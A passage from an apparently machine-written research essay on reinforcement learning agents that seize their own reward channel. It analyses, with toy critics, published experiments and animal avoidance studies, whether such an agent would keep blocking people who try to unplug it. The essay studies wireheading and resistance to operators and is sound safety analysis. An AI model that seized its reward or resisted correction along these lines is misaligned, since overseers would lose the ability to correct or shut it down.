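| Plain imitation of the data | 53.3 | 541 |
| ATAC, true rewards | 84.8 | 808 |
| ATAC, all rewards 0 | 94.0 | 999.7 |
| ATAC, random rewards | 92.3 | 998.9 |
| ATAC, reversed rewards | 91.5 | 997.6 |

The agents that learned from wrong rewards stayed upright longer and scored higher than the agent that learned from the true ones. None of the wrong rewards indicated that falling was bad.

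Li and colleagues explain this with a proof. A sufficiently pessimistic algorithm does nearly as well as possible under the rewards it was given, and it also does well under any other rewards that match them on the recorded steps and differ only outside the data. One such alternative charges a large penalty for every step outside the data. A policy can do well under that alternative only if it rarely leaves the data, so pessimism acts like a constraint to stay within them. The constraint is long-term: the agent avoids recorded actions too, if they tend to lead somewhere unrecorded later on. For the hopper, the researchers had deleted the steps on which it fell before they trained on wrong rewards. Falling therefore meant leaving the data, and the agent learned to stay on its foot. (The deletion doesn't explain the whole result. With the true rewards and the same deletion, the score was 88.1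 and episodes averaged 840 steps.)

The effect was far from universal. On hopper data from a mixture of policies, ATAC scored 101.5 with true rewards, 65.7 when every reward was 0, and 48.1 with reversed rewards, because there are many ways to stay within a varied dataset and not all of them are good. Conservative Q-learning's score on the same data fell from 79.7 to 1.9 when every reward was 0. Li and colleagues also chose the strength of the pessimism for each dataset by checking which setting scored best on the real task, help that an agent on its own would not have.

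### Would pessimism protect a pinned reward?

A reward of 0 at every step is effectively a pinned reward. Adding 1 to every reward raises the return of every unending stream by 100 without changing how policies compare. The hopper trained on zero rewards is therefore a close experimental analogue of the seized agent. It received the same reward whatever it did, and it still learned to avoid an outcome it had no record of.

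The parallel suggests that a pessimistic agent could guard its channel without any knowledge of what interference would do. Its data since the seizure contain only steps with the channel intact, so losing the channel would take it outside them. Li and colleagues prove that if the data cover only safe states, and some safe policy can stay within them, then the learned policy will very probably visit only safe states. If "safe" means that the cable is plugged in, their condition seems to describe the seized agent's record well. (In practice the guarantee is looser. When they removed every unsafe step from the data for 16 simulated safety tasks, ATAC kept within the limit on harm in 9 of them.)

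But the hopper's bad runs ended early, when it fell, while its good runs went on. Pessimism turns that difference into a preference for whatever the long runs had in common. The seized agent's record has no such difference, because it is a single unbroken run and no part of it ends badly. Li and colleagues' closest match for this is the half-cheetah, a simulated runner whose episodes always last 1,000 steps, however badly it runs. There, wrong rewards mostly produced policies no better than an imitation of the data. With conservative Q-learning on mediocre data, the score fell from 57.2 with true rewards to about 43 with any of the wrong ones. On data from random movements, it fell from 30.7 to 1.0 or lower.

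On this evidence, pessimism would lead a seized agent to keep doing what it has been doing, whether blocking hands or sitting idle in a quiet room.

That is a problem when a new kind of threat appears, because the protective action is then unfamiliar too. Extend the small critic from before so that each prediction is the sum of a shared bias, a number for the state and a number for the action. The agent has visited 99 states since the seizure and sat still in all of them. Starting from zeros, the bias and the number for sitting still take part in every correction and grow together, and training ends with both at 49.7. Now the first hand appears. The numbers for this new state and for blocking are still 0, so the critic predicts

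sitting still: 49.7 + 49.7 ≈ 99.5

blocking: 49.7 + 0 = 49.7

The true values are 50.5 for sitting still and 100 for blocking, so the critic has them almost exactly reversed. A rule that further lowers the value of unfamiliar actions would widen the gap. An agent that had often pushed objects aside for other reasons would give blocking a higher value and might do better.

Some kinds of pessimism would disappear under pinned reward. *Penalizing Infeasible Actions and Reward Scaling* trains its critic to give actions far outside the feasible range the lowest possible return, which pulls down the values near the edge of the data. That return is the minimum reward divided by 1 − γ, and the method can estimate the minimum reward from the data if it isn't known. If every reward in the data is pinned at 1, the estimated minimum is also 1, and the lowest return is 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. The critic would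 then learn to predict the maximum return for those actions.

A very pessimistic agent might also never reach this point. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) define an agent that considers a set of possible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward. They prove that, given an assumption about its models, such an agent can be made pessimistic enough that it very probably never causes an unprecedented event. An agent taking over its own reward channel would normally be unprecedented, so an agent that has done it was probably not that pessimistic.

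Cohen and Hutter's agent also needs help to act in new situations. Cohen explains on Hear This Idea that some model will always predict low reward for a novel action, and that when every option looks bad, the agent asks a mentor, who could be a human, to act for it. An agent that had seized its reward channel and met a strange new threat would find every option bad, including blocking the threat, so it would have to ask for help, and the obvious people to ask are those who want the channel back.

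### Optimism and novelty bonuses

Designers can also do the opposite and make the unfamiliar look attractive, so that the agent explores. Rashid and colleagues report that in the tabular case all provably efficient model-free algorithms rely on optimistic starting values. If rewards are at most 1, no action can be worth more than 1/(1 − γ), or 100 in the cable example, so this is a safe optimistic value. In ordinary tasks, the known actions are worth less than this, so the agent keeps trying others until it has learned their value. After the seizure, reward is pinned at 1, so the known actions are worth 100 too. The table of 100s described earlier is an optimistic critic, but it now rates known and untried actions equally.

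Because networks don't hold on to high starting values, Rashid and colleagues add the optimism separately, as a bonus that shrinks with experience:

value used for choosing = critic's prediction + C / (N + 1)^M

Here N counts how often the agent has taken the action in that state, and C and M set the size of the bonus and how fast it fades. Take C = 100 and M = 2, and an agent that has blocked 99 hands and ignored none. Its critic predicts 100 for blocking and 99 for ignoring, so without the bonus it would block. With the bonus, blocking is worth 100.01 and ignoring 199. The agent starts ignoring hands, and it will ignore at least nine before the bonus has faded enough for blocking to win again. At a 50% risk each time, the cable survives nine hands with a probability of 1 in 512. (This leaves out the bonus's effect on the critic's own training.)

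The critic's default still matters. If the critic were a table of zeros, ignoring would be worth 0 + 100 = 100, just below the 100.01 for blocking, so the agent would keep blocking. The bonus is designed to raise every untried action to the maximum return, so it can't raise one above an action that already earns that maximum.

Other designs reward novelty by adding a bonus, such as β/√N, where β sets its size, to the reward the channel delivers. If the agent computes this bonus internally and the seizure doesn't affect it, the total reward is no longer constant. It falls as the agent repeats itself, so the critic again has differences to learn from. But these differences reflect how often the agent has done something, not how dangerous it is. The critic would at first value a hand on the cable more than an empty room simply because the hand was new. For an action the agent has never taken,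 the bonus hasn't entered the critic's training, so the action's value again depends on how the network generalizes, which Rashid and colleagues say no one can predict.

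## How long lessons from before the seizure last

A critic that saw reward fail before the seizure can draw on that experience instead of relying on defaults. Suppose the agent used to earn an average of 0.6 per step, which gave ordinary states a value of 60. Occasionally, an operator took hold of the reward cable and unplugged it for about 110 steps. Delaying a return of 60 by 110 steps discounts it to about 20, so the critic learned to predict 20 when it saw a hand on the cable. Then the agent seized the channel, and the value of ordinary states rose to 100. The critic keeps training after the seizure, so its prediction for a hand on the cable could change.

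New experience can contradict what the critic learned before the seizure if hands appear again and full reward follows. In a neural network, training on other states can also overwrite the lesson, because the critic uses some of the same weights to value those states and the hand. The lesson may also remain unchanged because nothing in the new training affects it.

### Contradicted, overwritten or untouched

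Contradiction works quickly. Say the agent now controls a robot arm and blocks every hand. After each block the channel is intact, so the critic's target for the hand is 1 + 0.99 × 100 = 100. At a learning rate of 0.1, the prediction climbs from 20 to 28, then to 35.2, and after 22 blocked hands it has reached 92. (This is much faster than the 700 steps for the dead channel, because the critic already values the intact channel correctly.)

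Blocking hands erases the lesson from a critic with only state values, but an action-value critic can keep it. If the agent used to ignore hands, the critic learned the value of 20 for ignoring them, and blocking a hand raises only the value of blocking. If the critic stores its values in a table, the entry for ignoring stays at 20.

Overwriting doesn't require any hands at all. Take the small critic from before, in which each prediction is the sum of a shared bias and a private number for the state. Train it from zeros on 99 ordinary states worth 60 and on the hand, worth 20. The bias ends at 59.0 and the hand's private number at −39.0. After the seizure, the agent visits only the ordinary states, whose values have to rise by 40. The bias supplies 39.6 of that rise, so the prediction for the hand goes up too:

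before the seizure: 59.0 − 39.0 = 20

after the seizure: 98.6 − 39.0 = 59.6

The critic's predicted value for a hand has tripled without the agent seeing one. But that value is still about 40 below its predictions for everything else, as it was before, so an agent that chooses by comparing predictions would still block.

That difference disappears only if training changes the weights that distinguish a hand on the cable from other things. This can easily happen in a large network, since the same weights may also respond to gloves, cables and people walking past. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each update, can also change them. Learning from everyday errors restores the weights that the agent's everyday predictions need, but nothing restores the −39. If each update shrinks it by one millionth, it halves after about 690,000 updates.

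A table entry that the agent never revisits keeps its value permanently, though that value may become outdated. After the seizure, an outage of 110 steps followed by full reward is worth 33, so the old value of 20 is too low. This underestimate does no harm to the protection of the channel. A network that stops training at the seizure also keeps all its lessons.

### Deep Q-networks that repeated their mistakes

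Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018) showed in *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* that deep Q-networks can return to disasters they had learned to avoid. These agents combine Q-learning with a neural network critic, which usually trains on past steps stored in a replay buffer.

They designed one task, Adventure Seeker, to expose the problem. A player stands on a hill that slopes up to the right. The player's position is a number between 0 and 1, and each move shifts it left or right by 0.01, plus random noise. The reward at each step equals the position, so it increases as the player climbs. But a player who goes past either end falls off, and the episode ends. A simple policy of moving right below a certain point and left above it works well. The deep Q-network soon learned to play well and avoid falling. With further training, however, it collapsed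 into always moving right, and the player fell off again.

Another of their tasks, Cart-Pole, is closer to pinned reward. The agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole and receives a reward of 1 at every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the screen. The only possible failure is therefore the loss of a constant reward. A perfect policy never drops the pole, but the deep Q-network settled into a constant rate of failures per step.

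Lipton and colleagues attribute the relapses to the agent's success. Once an agent has learned not to fall, it stops producing data about falls. Falls then make up a shrinking share of the critic's training data, and nothing prevents the policy from drifting back towards them.

They argue that harsher punishment doesn't solve this, because the critic stops discouraging a catastrophe as soon as the replay buffer no longer contains it. They didn't test that claim, but arithmetic supports it for any lesson that fades by a constant proportion. If training erases half of a lesson every 100,000 updates, the lesson from a penalty ten times as large takes only about 330,000 more updates to fade to the same level.

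Lipton and colleagues also tried drawing catastrophic states from memory more often, which should help if the critic has simply forgotten them, but these agents did no better than ordinary deep Q-networks. They suggest that the agent also needs to learn about the states that lead up to a catastrophe. Q-learning with a neural network may also be unstable for other reasons. The agents clearly relapsed in these experiments, but it is unclear how much of this was due to forgetting.

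### A separate memory for danger

The remedy that worked was a second network, the fear model, which estimates the probability that a state will lead to catastrophe within a set number of steps. It has two stores of its own. When a catastrophe happens, the last few states before it go into a danger store, and the earlier states of that episode go into a safe store. Each update of the fear model draws half its examples from each store, so danger never becomes rare in its training, however long the agent goes without a catastrophe. The critic's target then includes a penalty for fear:

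target = r + γ × (highest prediction in s′) − λF(s′)

Here F(s′) is the fear model's estimate for the next state and λ sets the size of the penalty.

On Adventure Seeker, all the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs. On Cart-Pole, Lipton and colleagues at first counted only a few steps before each failure as dangerous. Some agents then survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the fear model gave a warning only during the last five moves, when it was too late to save the pole, so the researchers extended the danger period to 20 steps. They also tried three Atari games, counting every lost life as a catastrophe. The fear model improved the score in all three, and in Asteroids it also reduced the number of lives lost. In Seaquest the agent lost lives about as often as before, perhaps because it had learned to trade them for points.

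A fear model could keep a seized agent wary even though its reward never falls. Suppose the agent ignores a hand, the cable happens to stay in, and the fear model outputs 0.5 for the state that follows. With λ = 10, the critic's target for ignoring is

1 + 0.99 × 100 − 10 × 0.5 = 95

The fear model lowers the target for ignoring from 100 to 95, so the prediction for ignoring moves towards 95 and stays below the 100 for blocking.

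Every hand the agent blocks goes into the safe store, so it might seem that the fear would wear off anyway. The equal draws largely prevent this. Suppose that every state in the danger store shows a hand, and 1 in 100 states in the safe store does. A well-trained fear model would output 1 / (1 + 0.01), or about 99%, whenever it saw one. Even if half the safe states showed a hand, it would output 67%. If the same network trained on a plain record of 10,000 hands that led to a failure and a million that the agent blocked, it would output only about 1%. (As a probability, 99% is much too high if only half of all ignored hands pull the cable out. The exaggeration keeps the lesson alive.)

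In the experiments, the researchers decided which events counted as catastrophes. A seized agent would have a useful fear model only if its designers had marked interruptions of reward as catastrophes beforehand. The two stores, like FAITH's old records, would also have to survive the seizure.

*Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* makes the related argument that later gains can cancel early losses when reward and punishment feed into a single signal. The brain's separate system for learning fear may preserve the memory of danger while a person explores. In the article's simulations, a separate fear memory made learning safe and still efficient. Pinned reward is an extreme case because the later gains never end, and an ordinary critic has no separate fear memory to stop them from cancelling its early losses.

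### How long a replay buffer remembers

A replay buffer delays forgetting for as long as it contains the old failures. A common design holds a million steps and, once full, discards the oldest step whenever a new one arrives, so a million steps after the seizure it contains no failures. An agent that acts ten times per second reaches that point in about 28 hours.

An unlimited buffer never discards anything, but old failures become a smaller share of it as it grows. If the agent experienced 10,000 steps of failure before the seizure, they make up 0.01% of the record once it reaches 100 million steps, which takes about four months at ten steps per second. If each update uses 32 randomly chosen steps, about one update in 310 then includes an old failure. That would be enough for a critic stored as a table, because the entry for a failure doesn't change between those updates. A network's predictions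 for old failures can drift in between, and whether one example is enough to correct them depends on how much the failures have in common with everyday states.

Designers can also replay steps more often when the critic's predictions for them are badly wrong. This helps against forgetting, since a failure that the critic has begun to forget produces a large error and is replayed more often. It works only while the failure is still in the buffer.

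A stored step normally keeps the reward that the agent received at the time, so replaying an old outage still teaches the critic that reward was 0 while the cable was out, even though reward has been 1 ever since. But some systems recompute the reward of old steps with the current reward program. After a seizure, that program returns 1 for everything, including the recording of the unplugged cable, so replaying the outage would teach the critic that reward was 1 while the cable was out.

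Recent experiments are consistent with this. In *Assessing Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), agents using one of three learning methods trained on four parking tasks in sequence, with 500,000 steps on each, and were tested on all four throughout. Soft actor-critic, which has a replay buffer, kept its skill at perpendicular parking after the switch to diagonal parking, but lost it once the buffer was full and new steps had begun to replace the oldest. Proximal policy optimization, which trains on fresh data and then discards it, forgot soon after the switch. Drama, which trains its policy inside a learned world model, did too, so a world model doesn't by itself prevent forgetting.

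The parking agents had to learn a new skill that competed with the old one, while a seized agent with pinned reward has little new to learn. Once its critic predicts 100 everywhere, the critic's errors are close to zero and its weights hardly move. Most of the overwriting would therefore happen soon after the seizure, while predictions are climbing from 60 to 100. After that, the old lessons would fade more slowly, through processes such as weight decay and random noise in the updates. No experiment seems to have measured how fast these processes work when reward is constant. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that researchers have yet to quantify even the basic relation between forgetting and task similarity in reinforcement learning.

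Some network designs forget less. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Reducing Forgetting with Elephant Activation Functions* (Lan, Vasan and Mahmood, 2025) changes the activation function, the rule by which each unit in a network turns its input into an output. Each unit then responds and learns only within a narrow range of inputs, so a correction for one state affects fewer others. Value-based agents that used this function were considerably more resistant to forgetting. Such a network behaves a little more like a table, so a lesson about the cable would be more likely to last.

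### Animals that never find out

Psychologists faced a similar problem long before deep learning. An animal that avoids every shock no longer experiences any, so it isn't obvious why it keeps avoiding them. Kim, Shimojo and O'Doherty (2006), in *Is Avoiding an Aversive Outcome Rewarding?*, consider whether avoiding a bad outcome is itself a reward.

Orval Mowrer proposed an influential earlier answer, the two-factor theory, in 1947. In this theory, an animal first learns to fear a signal that comes before a shock, then learns any action that gets it away from the signal, because this reduces its fear. According to *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, these ideas still guide research on avoidance.

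On this theory, an animal that loses its fear should stop avoiding what it feared. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews evidence that it may not. In 1953, Richard Solomon, Leon Kamin and Lyman Wynne trained dogs to escape a shock by jumping over a barrier when a buzzer sounded. The researchers then sounded the buzzer repeatedly without any shock, which normally reduces fear. The dogs kept jumping long after the shock device had been turned off for good.

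In 1963, Kamin, Brimer and Black trained rats to avoid shocks, then measured their fear of the warning signal by playing it while the rats pressed a lever for food. A frightened rat stops pressing. Rats that had avoided the shock 27 times in a row showed less fear than rats with fewer successes, although they had the most practice at avoiding it. *Chapter 10 Summary*, from an Oxford University Press textbook on learning, likewise concludes that the strength of avoidance doesn't track visible fear. It adds that defenders of the theory responded by redefining fear as an internal state or expectation.

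A person's visible fear can differ from their expectation of harm. In a 2009 study, *Safety behaviours preserve threat beliefs*, Lovibond, Mitchell and colleagues taught people that certain neutral stimuli led to an electric shock and that pressing a button would prevent it. They then presented one stimulus repeatedly without the shock, and only one of two groups could still press the button. Having the button protected the learned fear from extinction. People who used it could not discover that the shock had stopped, because their button press explained its absence.

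In *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, Vervliet and Indekeu (2015) measured people's fear by their ratings of danger and their skin's sweat response. Fear fell while avoidance worked and rose sharply when the experimenters removed the option to avoid. The experimenters then extinguished the fear by presenting the stimulus without shock, but people started avoiding again once the option was restored.

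*Do safety behaviors preserve threat expectancy?* describes earlier findings on the harm done by safety behaviours as inconsistent, and suggests that it matters how completely the behaviour removes the threat. In both of its experiments, people who could prevent the shock entirely failed to learn that the danger had passed. Their case is the relevant one here, because an agent that blocks every hand is also completely protected.

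The sharp return of fear in Vervliet and Indekeu's experiment is the best sign in this research that a lesson can outlast a long run of successful prevention. The participants had evidently learned that the shock comes unless they prevent it. A state-value critic can represent this only if its observations include whether prevention is possible. Then "a hand, and my arm is free" and "a hand, and my arm is jammed" are different states. Blocking a hand contradicts the lesson for the free-arm state, but the prediction for the jammed-arm state could still be the 20 from before the seizure.

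### A habit that outlives the prediction of harm

The actor-critic arrangement may explain why avoidance can continue after fear has gone. The critic corresponds to fear, the actor stores the avoidance habit, and the same temporal-difference error trains both.

Take an animal that has had repeated shocks after a buzzer, with no way to avoid them. Its critic predicts −10 for the buzzer, and safety is worth 0. A barrier then becomes available, and the animal jumps. The error is 0 − (−10) = +10, which is a kind of relief. With a learning rate of 0.1, the critic's prediction rises to −9. The actor, which started with no preference between jumping and staying, adds a tenth of the error to its preference for jumping, and this goes from 0 to 1. The next jump produces an error of 9, and so on. The probability of jumping in the table comes from the Boltzmann rule, with the preference for staying fixed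 at 0:

| Successful jumps | Critic's prediction for the buzzer | Preference for jumping | Probability of jumping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −9 | 1 | 73% |
| 5 | −5.9 | 4.1 | 98% |
| 22 | −1.0 | 9.0 | 99.99% |
| 50 | −0.05 | 9.9 | 99.995% |

The habit is strongest when the critic has almost stopped predicting harm. If the experimenter then switches the shock off, the animal keeps jumping, because the error is close to zero on every trial and the actor barely changes. Even if the animal stays put by chance, it receives 0 where the critic predicted about 0, so its preference for jumping hardly weakens. This matches the dogs that kept jumping without any shock and the rats whose fear faded while their avoidance did not.

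Avoidance doesn't always last, though. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* (Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues, 2018) describes a temporal-difference model that Moutoussis and three co-authors published in 2008. The model divides the time after a warning light into steps. An animal that stays where it is receives a shock at step 6, about 10 seconds after the light. It can jump over a barrier to safety, which takes a little effort.

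The model reproduces an experiment in which rodents first received shocks that they couldn't avoid. The experimenters then gave them a way to jump to safety and switched off the shock at the same time. Over the next 20 trials the rodents jumped sooner and sooner. They kept jumping early for many trials, but after about 270 they were staying past the time when the shock used to arrive.

In the model, successful jumps soon contradict the bad prediction for step 1, but the later steps keep their low values because an animal that jumps early rarely reaches them. Occasionally it jumps a little late and passes through step 2 or 3 unharmed, and the prediction for that step improves. The animal then waits longer, reaches later steps and finds them harmless too, until it stops jumping. Moutoussis and colleagues also simulated a form of therapy in which the animal temporarily can't jump and has to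 sit through all six steps. The therapy only had to weaken the bad predictions enough for the animal to start exploring and learn the rest by itself.

A seized agent's critic could have a similar pattern of values. It may predict 100 when a hand appears, because blocking has always worked, and still predict 20 when a hand has closed around the plug, a situation the agent hasn't seen since before the seizure. If a hand got that far, the prediction would drop at once, and an agent that could still pull the hand away would have a reason to do so. This would be genuine protective motivation, but it would depend on a prediction that survived because the agent never came near that situation again.

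### From the critic to the actor

In the same way, the critic can lose a contradicted lesson after the actor has turned it into a habit. In the earlier example, the critic predicted 20 for a hand when the seizure happened. If the agent blocks the first hand, the channel remains worth 100 and the error is +80. The actor's preference for blocking rises by 8, which is enough to make blocking more than 99.9% likely the next time. Each further blocked hand raises the critic's prediction towards 100 and strengthens the habit, so the actor blocks almost every hand by the time the critic has lost the lesson.

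The result depends on what the agent does the first time. If it ignores the first hand and the cable stays in, the error is again +80, and the actor becomes almost certain to ignore the next hand. Because the critic learned before the seizure to predict a low value when a hand appears, the error strengthens whichever response the agent made when the cable stayed in. Blocking is the likely first response only if the agent already has some preference for it, for instance because it sometimes kept operators away from the cable before the seizure.

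A habit of this kind also requires an actor that stores action preferences separately from the critic. A deep Q-network has no such actor and always takes the action its critic rates highest. In soft actor-critic, the actor keeps adjusting to the critic's predictions and receives a bonus for varying its actions. If the critic predicts 100 for both blocking and ignoring, the bonus pushes the actor towards choosing each half the time. So whether the agent can keep guarding its cable after its critic stops predicting harm depends on the algorithm. Even if the habit lasts, it isn't protective motivation, and it covers only the threats that trigger the old response.

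### Where the comparison with animals fails

Jumping to avoid a shock takes effort, so in the model of Moutoussis and colleagues an animal that happens to stay put after the shocks have ended does slightly better than one that jumps. This small difference gradually weakens the habit. Under pinned reward, blocking a hand doesn't lower the agent's reward. When the agent ignores a hand by chance and nothing happens, the error is zero and the habit stays as strong as it was. In this respect a seized agent's habit could last longer than a rodent's. But the errors that might restore the habit are also missing, so if weight decay or noise weakens it, only a real failure would reveal the need for it.

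In the animal experiments the danger had gone, so continued avoidance was a mistake and the slow return to calm corrected it. The people who want the seized agent's cable may still be there. As long as avoidance works perfectly, the record looks the same whether or not the danger remains, so the process that rids a rodent of a pointless habit could rid the agent of a necessary one. A rodent that jumps too late while the shock is still on gets hurt and learns from it, but an agent that reacts too late might lose its channel.

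Krypotos and colleagues point out that learning from punishment can't fully explain avoidance in the wild, because an animal may not survive its first encounter with a predator. The psychologist Robert Bolles proposed that animals have inborn defensive reactions specific to their species. People can also learn to avoid something by watching others or being warned. A reinforcement learner has no inborn defences unless its designers supply them, and a model-free critic that learns only from its own reward can't learn from a warning.

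The animals in these experiments had already felt the shock they were avoiding, just as the agent had seen its own cable unplugged. An agent that has only lost games or run into walls has had no lessons about the cable, so even with perfect memory it would have none to remember.

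## Whether earlier lessons extend to threats against the reward channel

Before the seizure, reward usually fell because the agent had failed at a task, for example by losing a game or dropping a plate. Interruptions of the reward channel were rare. Even if the agent remembers all of its failures, they lower the critic's prediction for a hand on the cable only if the critic learned to associate low reward with a feature that the hand shares with those failures.

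The critic's network responds to features, which can be any aspect of a situation that the agent's observations reveal. Several features usually appear together when reward falls, and the critic may tie the loss to any of them:

| Feature that came with low reward | Does a hand on the seized cable have it? |
|---|---|
| The agent had failed at a task | No, because the agent has no task left to fail at |
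| Nobody had pressed the reward button | That depends on the seizure. If the agent bypassed the button, nobody has pressed it since, and reward has been perfect anyway. If the agent jammed the button down, a threat could release it |
| The supervisor was away | No, because the threat arrives with a person |
| A sensor had gone dead | Only once the cable is out |
| Someone was holding the cable | Yes |

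The lesson about the supervisor would mislead the critic. If reward used to come from a person who watched the agent work, the critic learned to predict more reward when someone was in the room, so it would raise its prediction when an engineer walked in to unplug the reward cable. The dead sensor does signal a real loss, but too late to prevent it. An agent that had learned that lesson and had a free arm might repair the channel by plugging the cable back in, but it would not protect the channel beforehand.

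### Which link gets the credit

Suppose a person rewards the agent by pressing a red button on the wall. The press sends current through a wire behind the wall, and a computer turns the current into a reward of 1. The press and the current both come before every reward, so either would predict it.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes how a simple learning rule might assign credit among such candidates. When a reward differs from the prediction, the rule changes the value of whatever the agent has in mind at the time. If most of the credit goes to things that come slightly before the surprise, the reward signal is a poor candidate because it comes too late. The rule may also give more credit to things the agent senses directly than to things it knows about only in the abstract. The first good predictor tends to keep the credit, because an accurate prediction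 leaves no error to learn from. Byrnes calls this "Finders Keepers", and psychologists who study conditioning call it blocking.

Blocking is easy to reproduce in a small critic that adds up one value for the press and one for the current, both starting at 0:

prediction = value of the press + value of the current

At first the agent knows only about the press, whose value rises to 1. Later it discovers the wire and can tell when current is flowing. The error is now 1 − (1 + 0) = 0, so the value of the current stays at 0. If the agent had known about both from the start, each would have ended up with a value of 0.5.

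The critic that learned about the press first still predicts 1 if someone cuts the wire while the button is down, but it predicts 0 if someone takes the button away. An agent that relied on this critic would therefore guard the button and ignore the wire.

Byrnes makes the same point about how an agent would seize its channel. An agent that can see the button will probably want it pressed, and may take control of it. It needn't want to break open the wall and short the wire, even if it knows exactly how buttons work. If it did short the wire once, its values would change and it would want to do it again. Knowing that the wire carries the reward is therefore different from valuing the wire. (A planning agent could treat the press and the current as rival hypotheses about where reward comes from, as Cohen, Hutter and Osborne propose.)

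Faults in the channel can undo the blocking. If the wire sometimes comes loose, the agent receives 1 for a press with current and 0 for a press without it. The only values that fit both cases are 0 for the press and 1 for the current. A few such faults before the seizure could move the value from the button to the wire, if the agent can tell presses with current from presses without it.

In most simulations, a critic can't learn about threats to the reward channel from earlier experience, because the channel isn't part of the simulated world. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a platform where it is. The reward is the difference between the positions of two blocks, a base block and an offset block, along one axis. To send a new reward, a program places the offset block relative to the base block's original position. If the agent knocks the offset block, the reward is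 wrong until the next one arrives. If it pushes the base block, every later reward is wrong by the same amount. An agent that had bumped into the blocks by accident would have seen its reward change with their positions, so its critic could learn about the blocks. The paper concentrates on the platform's design and leaves extensive experiments for later.

### A lesson from the seizure itself

The seizure may also teach the critic something about the channel, because reward jumps when the agent takes over. Suppose the agent used to earn 0.6 per step, and then seized the channel by attaching a metal clip that it can see at all times. Give the small critic from before its shared bias and one other number, which counts only when the clip is in place. Before the seizure the bias was 60 and the clip's number was 0. Afterwards every state is worth 100, and each correction raises both numbers equally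 until they add up to 100:

with the clip: 80 + 20 = 100

without the clip: 80

The critic now predicts a loss if the clip comes off, although the agent has never lost it. If training also replays old steps from before the seizure, the bias returns to 60 and the clip's number rises to 40, which matches the true loss if losing the clip would send the agent back to work. The critic learns this from the contrast with the lower reward before the seizure, so the result is consistent with the argument that a critic can't learn to value a threat from constant reward.

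However, this critic has learned only about the clip, so it still predicts 100 if someone unplugs the computer and leaves the clip in place. If the agent seized the channel by changing a line of code that it never observes again, the critic has no feature to attribute the rise to, so the whole rise goes into the bias.

An agent may also value the clip without guarding it. While a hand is reaching for the clip, the clip is still on and the state still looks worth 100. To act in time, the agent has to connect the reaching hand with the loss of the clip, either by having experienced that sequence before or by imagining it.

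### Does the agent want reward, the button, or neither?

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner argues that deep reinforcement learning agents won't come to value the reward signal as their main goal. Turner also argues that reward acts on the agent by "chiseling cognition into the agent's network" rather than by measuring how good an outcome is. *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes both claims and accepts them in a narrower form.

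A reader's comment on *Reward button alignment* retells Turner's example. A person trains a robot by pressing a button each time the robot puts trash in the trash can. Each press strengthens whatever thoughts and movements led to the trash going in. Later the robot finds out what the button does. It leaves the button alone because nothing has ever strengthened a tendency to press it, and because pressing it would turn the robot into one that cares about buttons instead of trash.

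Such a robot is unlikely to seize its reward channel for the sake of reward. It might do so by accident, or to stop people from changing what it cares about. It might then fight off an engineer to keep clearing up trash, but that isn't protective motivation.

Byrnes expects an agent to want its button pressed if its designers set up the training to produce that desire. He compares the button to an addictive drug. People become addicted by taking a drug rather than by hearing about it, so the agent needs to experience a few presses. It also has to see them happen, for instance through a video feed, so that a visible event reliably comes just before the reward. Other sources of reward, such as a bonus for curiosity, have to be weaker than the button or switched off. He thinks a few presses suffice because the agent can plan, just as someone who has had one delicious meal at a restaurant can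 book a table and work out which bus to take back.

This agent wants the button press itself, much as a hungry person wants food rather than a signal in the brain. It would resist anyone who might take the button away, because its value function assigns low value to a future without presses. It could resist even if it had never lost the button before.

Byrnes considers both arguments correct. He reads Turner's as showing that a desire for the button isn't inevitable, and his own as showing that designers can produce one. He also describes how programmers could avoid producing it. They pause the agent when it sends an email, score the email, and restart the agent with the reward delivered directly. The agent sees nothing between sending the email and being rewarded, so the credit goes to sending the email rather than to any part of the channel.

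### The assumptions behind the disagreement

Much of the difference comes from the learning algorithm each has in mind. Byrnes suggests that Turner was mostly thinking of model-free methods such as proximal policy optimization. These methods use a critic only to compute errors during training, and the trained actor chooses without using it. A low prediction for a smashed button therefore has no effect on the agent's choices until the agent has been in that state and trained on the result. In the planning agents that Byrnes describes, the value function rates each plan before the agent acts. A plan that lets someone smash the button includes the smashed button, so the agent can reject the plan the first time it considers it.

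They also differ in what comes just before the reward. Turner's robot is busy with trash when the reward arrives, whereas Byrnes's agent is watching a hand press a button. The same rule for assigning credit could produce both outcomes.

Continued learning also affects what the agent wants. One reader of *Reward button alignment* doubted that the agent would end up wanting the button pressed, since its desire might generalize to something strange that only resembles a press. Byrnes replied that if the agent came to want other red buttons pressed, it would press them, receive nothing, and soon learn that only the real one brings reward. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes the same process on a larger scale, in which learning makes an agent's motivations match its reward function more and more closely, including the function's errors.

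Pinned reward removes the disappointment that Byrnes's reply relies on. After the seizure, pressing a toy button brings a reward of 1, and so does leaving every button alone. While the channel works, experience will never correct an agent that wrongly values the toy. The agent might spend years guarding the toy and let someone unplug the computer. The agent's values at the time of the seizure are therefore especially important.

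The same reader pointed out that drug addicts often want to stop wanting the drug. Byrnes attributes this to their other drives, so he would have the designers switch off competing rewards first. Another reader asked whether the agent would come to value only presses, or also the things it had used to predict them, such as useful information and resources. These broader values could help protect the channel. An agent that had learned to value keeping control of its equipment would have a reason to resist an engineer at the power supply, even if it had never connected the power supply with its reward.

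An agent may not need a strong desire for reward to protect its reward channel. In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, wanting more reward if other things are equal, from a strong one, caring only about reward. He thinks the weak drive is more likely, and says that a robot with a remote-controlled reward button "might or might not" want to grab the remote. A seized agent loses no reward by blocking a hand, so a weak drive could be enough if the agent sees the connection between the hand and its reward and has no competing desire.

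### A critic that overlooked a missing coin

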